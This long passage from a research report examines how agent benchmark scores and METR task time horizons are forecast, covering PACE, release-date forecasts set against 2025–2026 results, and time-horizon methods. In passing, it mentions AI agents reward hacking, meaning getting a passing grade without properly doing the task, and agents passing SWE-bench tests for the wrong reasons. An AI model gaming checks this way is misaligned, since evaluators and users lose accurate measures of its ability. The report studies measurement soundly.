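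PACE picks 100 questions for each agent benchmark. It chooses some because models' results on them correlate with the agent scores, and others because they also capture much of the overall pattern of differences between models. A regression then predicts a model's agent score from its results on these questions. Song and colleagues tested this on 14 models. For each model, they chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, then predicted the score of the one left out.

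| Agent benchmark | Average error, points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

A full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600, while most of the ordinary questions cost less than a cent each. A random sample of the agent tasks large enough to predict equally well would cost about 100 times as much to run as PACE.

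Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error in the table but rank the models least accurately. Both results make sense if the 14 models' scores lie within a few points of each other, since even a poor predictor then makes small errors. A developer using these predictions to choose between two of the models would still get their order wrong about one time in five.

Song and colleagues also show how misleading an in-sample fit can be with so few models. They tried the lasso, a standard regression method that selects questions and fits their weights together. On SWT-bench, it reproduced the scores of all 14 models with an error that rounds to zero, but its average error was 7.8 points on models left out of the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, its rank correlation fell from 1.00 for models in the fit to 0.15 for models left out.

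PACE does much better, but the same danger remains. It has almost 60,000 questions to choose from, and 13 models can produce only 8,192 patterns of right and wrong answers, so some questions will match the order of the agent scores by chance. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 selected questions come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages, although repairing the code requires no images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models sharply, whereas nearly all the models can answer the ordinary coding questions. That may be right, but a developer who trained a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it any better at fixing bugs.

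The test is also closer to filling gaps than to forecasting. Eleven of the 14 models share the set with another model from the same company, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5, so the regression has usually been fitted to a model similar to the one it predicts. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike those in the fit and recommend updating the set periodically. A forecaster would also need new agent scores to predict results in a different harness.

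*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* similarly distinguishes filling in missing scores from extrapolating to stronger models. Its method, BenchPress, is more accurate than observational scaling laws at filling in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 76.7% of the scores are missing. But the paper recommends observational scaling laws for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

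### What high correlations between benchmarks conceal

Strong correlations between benchmarks would suggest that any of them could predict agent scores. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different types.

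Release dates can produce much of this agreement. Models from 2025 beat models from 2020 on almost everything, so any two tests that include both groups will rank them similarly. Suppose, as an invented example, that scores on two tests rise by 15 points a year, and that each model's score on each test deviates from that trend by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 6 points. The correlation between the tests would be about 0.93 across models released evenly over five years. It would be about 0.12 across models released within the same six months, so someone choosing between two new models would learn almost nothing about one test from the other.

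Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. The models with measured time horizons range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which pushes up correlations with other benchmarks that cover a long period. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on other tests.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models by period to see whether the common component survives. With 19 models pooled across periods and five tests, the first principal component held 90% of the variance. A separate analysis of four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a harder mathematics test) gave these results for the last three periods:

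| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation after reasoning models arrived, but there is too little data to establish that. With four models and four tests, even random scores could easily produce a first component that explains half the variance, so the 64% figure is weak evidence. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second component in the last period is not statistically firm. One would also expect a decline from a narrower range of ability, even if models had not become more specialised.

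Saturation narrows the range further, because once most models score near 100% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise. On ARC-AGI, the formula behind the ECI gives scores of 25% for a model with an ECI of 140 and 72% for one at 150, but about 96% and 99% for models at 160 and 170. Both pairs are 10 ECI points apart, but the gap in scores shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 3. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty helps, because a harder test can separate models that all score near 100% on an easier one. It can't help much with the most capable models until enough models have scores on the harder test.

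The harness adds another uncertainty. Ho and colleagues took some scores from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use consistent setups, and others from outside sources that generally don't run every model in the same harness. Their formula has no term for the harness, so if a developer reports a model's score in an unusually good one, the gain shows up as capability or as unexplained error. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a harness that raised a score from 50% to 70% would add 4 points to the model's estimated index if no other scores corrected the estimate. Claude's unexpectedly high scores on SWE-bench Verified could therefore come partly from harnesses, although specialised training is also a plausible explanation.

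### How general is the common factor?

Defenders of a single capability score can reply that the same factor keeps appearing in different data. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variance. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the data behind the ECI explained about half. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, at 0.30 for GPQA's science questions, 0.25 for the easier tiers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. That analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023, so very old tests can't explain the result. PACE adds some support, because its models came out around the same time and their scores on ordinary questions still predicted their ranking as agents fairly well.

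This is good evidence that the correlations are not purely an artefact of dates, but it is less reassuring for agent forecasts. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller component whose largest positive weights were all on agent benchmarks: The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment. Benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the lowest. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores to run the analysis. Still, it suggests that agent ability is among the things a general score is most likely to mispredict.

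Epoch AI also considers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything when developers improve it, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests separate abilities, though that training could generalise widely.

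Whether benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability or several matters most when developers change their priorities. Scores on mathematics and science should keep predicting agent scores if they all depend on the same ability. If they depend on several, the relation will last only while developers keep investing in all of them, and a company that concentrated on agents could produce models with much higher agent scores than their general scores would predict.

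A forecaster can partly allow for this by adding a correction for each developer. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models scored higher on software engineering than on their general index in most generations, including recent ones, so a correction fitted to older Claude models would have helped with newer ones. A similar correction for mathematics would have worked less well, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general index, while earlier models fell further short.

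## Release date as a predictor, and how a 2025 forecast turned out

Forecasting the scores of future models requires an input whose future value is already known. Next year's models have no test results yet, and most leading developers no longer disclose training compute, but the date is always available. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasts based on release date with forecasts based on compute, then used release date to predict agent scores for January 2026. Later results allow a check on most of those predictions.

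### Six routes to a benchmark score

Each route starts from either release date or training compute. Two of the six go straight to the benchmark score through a sigmoid:

y = σ(ax + b)

The other four use a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of ability, then a sigmoid to turn that measure into a score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

- x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute.
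- z is either the first principal component of a model's other benchmark scores or its Elo rating from users' votes on the site Chatbot Arena.
- y is the benchmark score, from 0 to 1.
- a to f are fitted constants, and σ is the same function as in the earlier formulas.

Substituting the straight line into the second sigmoid gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also a sigmoid in x. The two-step forecasts therefore have the same shape as the direct ones and differ only in the data used to estimate the slope. Direct forecasts estimate it from the few frontier models with scores on the target benchmark, while two-step forecasts estimate c from the frontier models' ratings and e from every model with a score. The two-step forecasts therefore assume that general ability relates to benchmark scores in the same way for leading models as for weaker ones.

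Developers often train small models on far more data than is optimal for the compute used, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore first replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Llama-3-8B, for instance, used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, but with the constants given earlier, a better split between model size and data would have reached the same loss with about half of that.

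### What the backtest did and didn't test

The team checked the routes by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting newer ones. These are the typical errors (root mean square) on frontier models:

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted better than compute when either intermediate measure was used, and about as well when neither was. The gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is probably too small to matter, given how few frontier models there were. For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used date to predict Elo and Elo to predict performance, because nearly all the leading models had Elo ratings but many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component. Elo ratings also have no maximum, although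 they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool.

The six benchmarks in this backtest tested skills such as graduate-level science, hard mathematics and following instructions, and none involved an agent. All 38 models were open-weight and released between March 2023 and September 2024, whereas the agent forecasts were mainly about closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some test windows were as short as two months. Some scores also look unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.01 on hard mathematics, below Llama-3.2-1B's 0.03, probably because of how it formatted its answers.

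Elo ratings can also miss large differences in agent performance. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Among the 14 with Elo ratings, the correlation between Elo and SWE-bench score was 0.74. GPT-4o mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ratings of 1274 and 1284 but solved 8% and 33% of the tasks. The ratings come from users' votes on chat answers, which apparently reflected little of what made Claude the better agent.

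### The forecasts and the results

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the team made separate forecasts for its own simple harness and for the best public harnesses. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public harnesses had scored nearly twice as high on SWE-bench as the team's own. The team fitted the public-harness forecasts to its own results and leaderboard results combined.

| Benchmark | Harness | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest comparable result | Verdict |
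|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 76.8% | Too low by 23 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best available | 87% | 80.9% | Too high by 6 points |
| Cybench | Simple | 55% | 55%, for a model from September 2025 | Too low, by an uncertain amount |
| Cybench | Best available | 66% | 82% | Too low by 16 points |
| RE-Bench | Simple | 0.73 | None | No fair score possible |

The three forecasts with a clear margin had a root-mean-square error of about 0.16, compared with 0.095 for the same route in the backtest. A larger error is unsurprising for forecasts made almost a year ahead on a different kind of benchmark.

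### SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness

The fairest check on the 54% forecast uses a harness that stays nearly the same across models. mini-SWE-agent gives every model only a Bash shell, and its maintainers say on the SWE-bench site that they don't tune it to raise scores. Epoch AI's SWE-bench series would be a worse choice because scores rose significantly after its February 2026 upgrade.

The forecast was already too low in July 2025, when mini-SWE-agent reached 65%, according to the SWE-bench team's news page. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports the maintainers' full run of recent models, in which Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, came first with 76.8%.

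The miss is easier to judge in time than in percentage points. The forecast curve is a straight line when scores are expressed as log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). Pimpale and colleagues expected 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028, which correspond to log-odds of 0.16 and 2.20, a gain of about 1.0 a year. On that line, scores would reach 77% around January 2027, so the forecast was about a year behind.

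It fell further behind during 2026. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran successive generations in mini-SWE-agent and published the scores on its SWE-bench leaderboard:

| Developer | Scores of successive models, % |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5: 76.4; Opus 4.6: 78.2; Opus 4.7: 82.0; Opus 4.8: 88.6; Opus 5: 97.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 69.0; GPT-5.1: 69.8; GPT-5.2: 75.8; GPT-5.4: 78.2; GPT-5.5: 82.6; GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.2 |
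| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 54.4; Gemini 3 Pro: 76.4; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78.8 |

Small differences in this table don't mean much. In the maintainers' run, GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, three points lower than in the table, and Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. The overall rise is far larger than these differences. The simple-harness score passed 90% by June 2026, about a year and a half before the forecast date. Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0% in Vals AI's runs, came out on 9 June, as van Weelie (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

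Much of the late improvement came on tasks that take a person longer. Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the tasks that would take a developer under 15 minutes, but only 40% of those that would take one to four hours. Opus 5 solved 98% of the shorter tasks and 90% of the longer ones. Only 45 of the 500 tasks take more than an hour, so a model can become much better at long tasks without raising its overall score much.

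The two simple harnesses in this comparison aren't the same. Pimpale and colleagues capped messages and tokens, which would have cut short some of the long runs that newer models make use of. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.09 million tokens per task, just above their cap of 2 million, but GPT-5 scored 69.0% with an average of only 0.58 million. The token cap therefore can't explain most of the miss, though the message cap may explain some of it.

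A more likely reason is that developers changed how they trained models. Nearly all the models used for the forecast came from a period when pretraining drove most progress. Reasoning models such as o1 then broke with that pattern, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned they might. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could also have raised agent scores faster than chat ratings, which would have changed the relationship between Elo and SWE-bench. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

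### SWE-bench Verified in the best harnesses

With the best harnesses, the error went the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the top score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below both the curve's 87% and the median forecast of 88% in a survey of 421 people. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too optimistic. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the scenario predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

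Part of the curve's error may come from mixing harnesses. If most results from elaborate harnesses came from newer models, the fit would have attributed some of the gain from better harnesses to better models and extended it into the future. The forecasts put the two kinds of harness 33 points apart in January 2026, but the actual gap between the top scores was about 4 points.

Another possible explanation is that flawed tasks held scores near 80%. Epoch AI doubted this at the time because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors, and its own runs had solved 87% of the tasks at least once. Later scores support Epoch AI's doubt. According to an online overview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, gives a score of 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6.

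Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That date was only a few weeks too early, or about three months too early if one counts only models available to the public. However, their score forecast for January was too high. The top score had barely moved for months and then jumped by 13 points, which a smooth curve can't reproduce.

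Memorised fixes could account for some of the improvement. The summary page *SWE-bench* describes how Anthropic checked for this by having a Claude model estimate how likely it was that each fix came from memory. The improvement remained after strict filtering, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole jump between models. But 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, so a score of 97% still suggests that agents pass some tests for the wrong reasons.

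### Cybench and RE-Bench

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a system. Simple harnesses give similar scores on it, at least for older models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks both in Pimpale and colleagues' harness and in the original tests, reported in Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024). The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% both in Pimpale and colleagues' harness and on Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*.

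By the end of 2025, the best score was 82%, from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic tested on 39 of the 40 tasks. The forecast of 66% for the best harnesses was too low, and so was the survey's median forecast of 62%. According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The simple-harness forecast of 55% is harder to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 55% in September 2025, according to TakeOverBench's copy of the official leaderboard. Anthropic measured 60% for the same model, a difference of about two tasks. If the two setups give scores that close, Opus 4.5 would have scored well above 55% in a simple harness too. Anthropic's setup was also fairly simple, with a code editor and a terminal, although the machine had standard hacking tools.

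Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. According to the summary page *Cybench*, Claude Opus 4.6, available by February 2026, solved every task in every attempt on a 35-task subset. Even if it had failed all five tasks left out of the subset, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark, so it almost certainly came close to 90%, and may have passed it, before the interval began.

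RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. The forecast was 0.73, and Epoch AI reports 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro at the end of 2025. The two figures may measure different things, so the gap may not show another large underestimate. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It gave the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each remaining task and, for most tasks, counted the best attempt.

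Keeping the best attempt can raise a score substantially. If single attempts at a task follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the best of 16 will average about 1.05. Pimpale and colleagues took their RE-Bench data from METR and didn't know the details of the harness, so their paper doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. Scores also vary between versions of the same model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for its successor.

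The forecast also depended on a guess about the highest possible score. Pimpale and colleagues made their curve level off at 1.67, while Epoch AI's average of the task maximums is 1.82 and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) puts the limit at around 2.0. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for when agents would reach a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any plausible result would have fallen inside it.

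### Why date works, and when it stops working

A later date doesn't make a model better. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that date works because it stands in for growing compute and improving algorithms. On a public leaderboard it also stands in for better elicitation. A simple way to write this is

z(t) = p·C(t) + q·A(t) + r·H(t)

where z is ability as a benchmark measures it, t is the date, C is the logarithm of compute, A is the quality of algorithms and training methods, and H is the quality of elicitation. The weights p, q and r say how much each one matters. If C, A and H all grow at steady rates, z rises in a straight line, and date predicts it well without anyone having to measure the three causes. Compute alone captures only the first of them.

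The same property means that a fit to release dates can't separate the causes of improvement. In the simple-harness forecast, the slope of 1.0 log-odds a year would be the same whether growth in compute contributed 0.7 and better training methods 0.3, or the other way round. If investment stopped growing and compute stayed flat, though, going from 54% to 90% would take almost seven years in the first case and about three in the second, instead of two. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubled about every nine months, but that reflects past spending and the pace could change.

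The rate can also increase. The best simple-harness score rose from 34% for o1 in December 2024, in Pimpale and colleagues' harness, to 76% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in mini-SWE-agent, a rate of about 2.0 log-odds per year. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the rate was about 3.5. These rates are rough, because the harness changed in the first comparison and a few tasks make a large difference to log-odds near 100%, but both are well above the curve's assumed rate of 1.0. We can't tell from the dates whether larger training runs, better post-training or longer runs were responsible.

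Release date also can't distinguish between models released together, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which solved 15% and 8% of the SWE-bench tasks in Pimpale and colleagues' harness. Once scores approach 100%, there is little improvement left to predict, and Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models for that reason. Forecasts of time horizons avoid this limit because task length has no maximum, but they too usually extrapolate from release dates.

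## How task time horizons are estimated

METR's time horizons compare AI models, from GPT-2 to the agents of 2026, by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Because a horizon comes from a fitted curve, it depends on the tasks, the people METR timed and the harness.

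### From test runs to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person at most 30 seconds. One example is picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The remaining seven are the RE-Bench research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each.

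METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. If METR has no usable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts every task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve for each agent:

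P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

- t is the task's human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t = h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.
- β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent's fitted log-odds of success are 4.2 − 0.6·log₂(minutes). A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of zero, which the curve reaches at log₂(minutes) = 4.2/0.6 = 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which the curve reaches at log₂(minutes) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 4.69, or about 26 minutes. The same curve gives a 98.5% chance of success on a one-minute task and 24% on an eight-hour one.

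The 80% horizon in this example is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios for real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At those ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 20 to 30 minutes.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of similar length, and an agent's success rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for an agent is therefore unrelated to how long it takes a person.

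Repeated runs also add less information than one would expect from their number. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data and found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and the fitted probabilities correct, the figure would be about 60%.

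### What a published horizon refers to

METR first tries each model on a small development set of tasks to choose a harness, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing grade without properly doing the task, and change the score if necessary.

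A published horizon therefore describes an agent, meaning a model and its harness together, even though METR's chart labels each point with the name of a model. Choosing a harness for each model probably gives a fairer picture of what people could do with it than using the same harness for every model. But when two models ran in different harnesses, the harnesses may account for part of the gap between their horizons. METR has also directly compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex.

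The horizon also depends on whose times are used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real changes to METR's own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The agents performed as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's context.

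Failed human attempts are another source of uncertainty. On tasks longer than a minute in the original suite, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of its averages. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

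The growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice too long, but horizons would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

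This reassurance doesn't apply to errors that grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have probably grown faster than the published trend.

### The first estimates of the doubling time

METR estimates growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In March 2025, it put the doubling time at about seven months. The paper's exact figure is 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), based on models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend.

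The choice of period and tasks affected the doubling time much more. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates explain part of this difference. The estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and they may be especially low for the easier tasks. That would exaggerate the gap in length between easy and hard tasks, making the time horizon appear to grow faster than it did.

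In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. On this suite, the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubled about every 4.3 months. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original estimate of seven months, which covered models released since 2019. The change of suite raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by only about 20%. METR (2026) acknowledged that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

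These doubling times lead to very different forecasts. Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold in a year, while those that double every 4.3 months grow almost sevenfold.

### Precision near the top of the suite

Within months, agents had become too capable for the new suite to measure their horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap that would take nearly 16 months to cover at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

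Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the imprecision to near-saturation of the suite and a shortage of long tasks, many of which have only a guessed human time. With the slope from the earlier example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would solve on average 5.9 out of ten eight-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon would solve 7.2. Chance alone could easily produce that gap with so few tasks. The upper end of the interval is especially uncertain because the suite has few tasks hard enough to rule out a much longer horizon.

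When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Forecasters can still conclude that a model measured above 16 hours is well ahead of one with a two-hour horizon. But comparisons between two models above 16 hours mean little, and a trend that relies heavily on such measurements is much less certain than one fitted to earlier models.

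### The update of November 2026

METR responded on November 20, 2026, with new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines time horizons with other evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research. It includes diagnostics for the horizons, robustness checks and a modelling method for MCI, one of the two capability indices that stayed on trend when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster.

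The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

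That is faster than forecasters had expected from the older trend. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would put the longest horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for some acceleration, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If a work week means 40 hours, the reported result is at about the level she gave a 20% chance of exceeding. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growth from 40 hours at the new rate would reach 167 hours around mid-2027.

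The longer tasks remove the old limit on measurable horizons, but timing people on them is harder. Each attempt at a week-long task takes a professional a week, and it may fail. If METR had to estimate many of these human times, errors in the estimates could affect the new horizons more than they affected the old ones.

METR also tested work that requires judgement and gives little quick feedback. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful, but Faisal writes that no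 model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

One explanation for the weakness is that developers can apply reinforcement learning more easily where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, than where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Similarly, OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

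These results show a gap in current ability but don't necessarily mean slower growth. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, for instance when a task was novel or its environment kept changing. But agents improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and on the rest. The ratings for designing evaluations also improved over the past year. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so for now the 3.6-month figure applies only to work that METR can grade clearly.

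### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they represent the same improvement, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this with a flexible curve:

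log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, which is the same for every model and never falls as human time increases. In a more elaborate version, each task's difficulty can also differ from what its human time suggests, and similar tasks can share part of that difference.

They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for these models than a 2-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon across most of that interval.

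To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 for longer tasks. To move its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, a model would have to gain 0.33 in log-odds, enough to raise its chance of solving a task from 50% to 58%. To move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it would have to gain 2.0, enough to raise that chance from 50% to 88%.

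Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks left out of the fit by splitting the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions did better than a straight-line fit on all 12 measures of accuracy, with much of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. This is good evidence that the flat region is real for METR's tasks, but it doesn't test forecasts of future models, because every model was in the fit.

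GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the first few doublings after it were largely in the flat region, where they required relatively little improvement. Later models have had to improve much more for each doubling, so Nguyen and Fithian's finding doesn't make recent progress less impressive. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their method, like METR's, estimates horizons without using release dates.

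Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, α. After rescaling, these were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line curve, and matched them more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks the length of task an agent can do. If so, extrapolating the chart would give a reasonable forecast of ability, but the hours on its axis would be less trustworthy.

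Time horizons are hardest to interpret above 30 hours, the limit of the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time beyond that point. If difficulty levels off again, a modest improvement in ability could raise horizons from a week to a month. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. The relation between human time and difficulty also varies between fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically useful tasks.

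## What predicts the growth of time horizons

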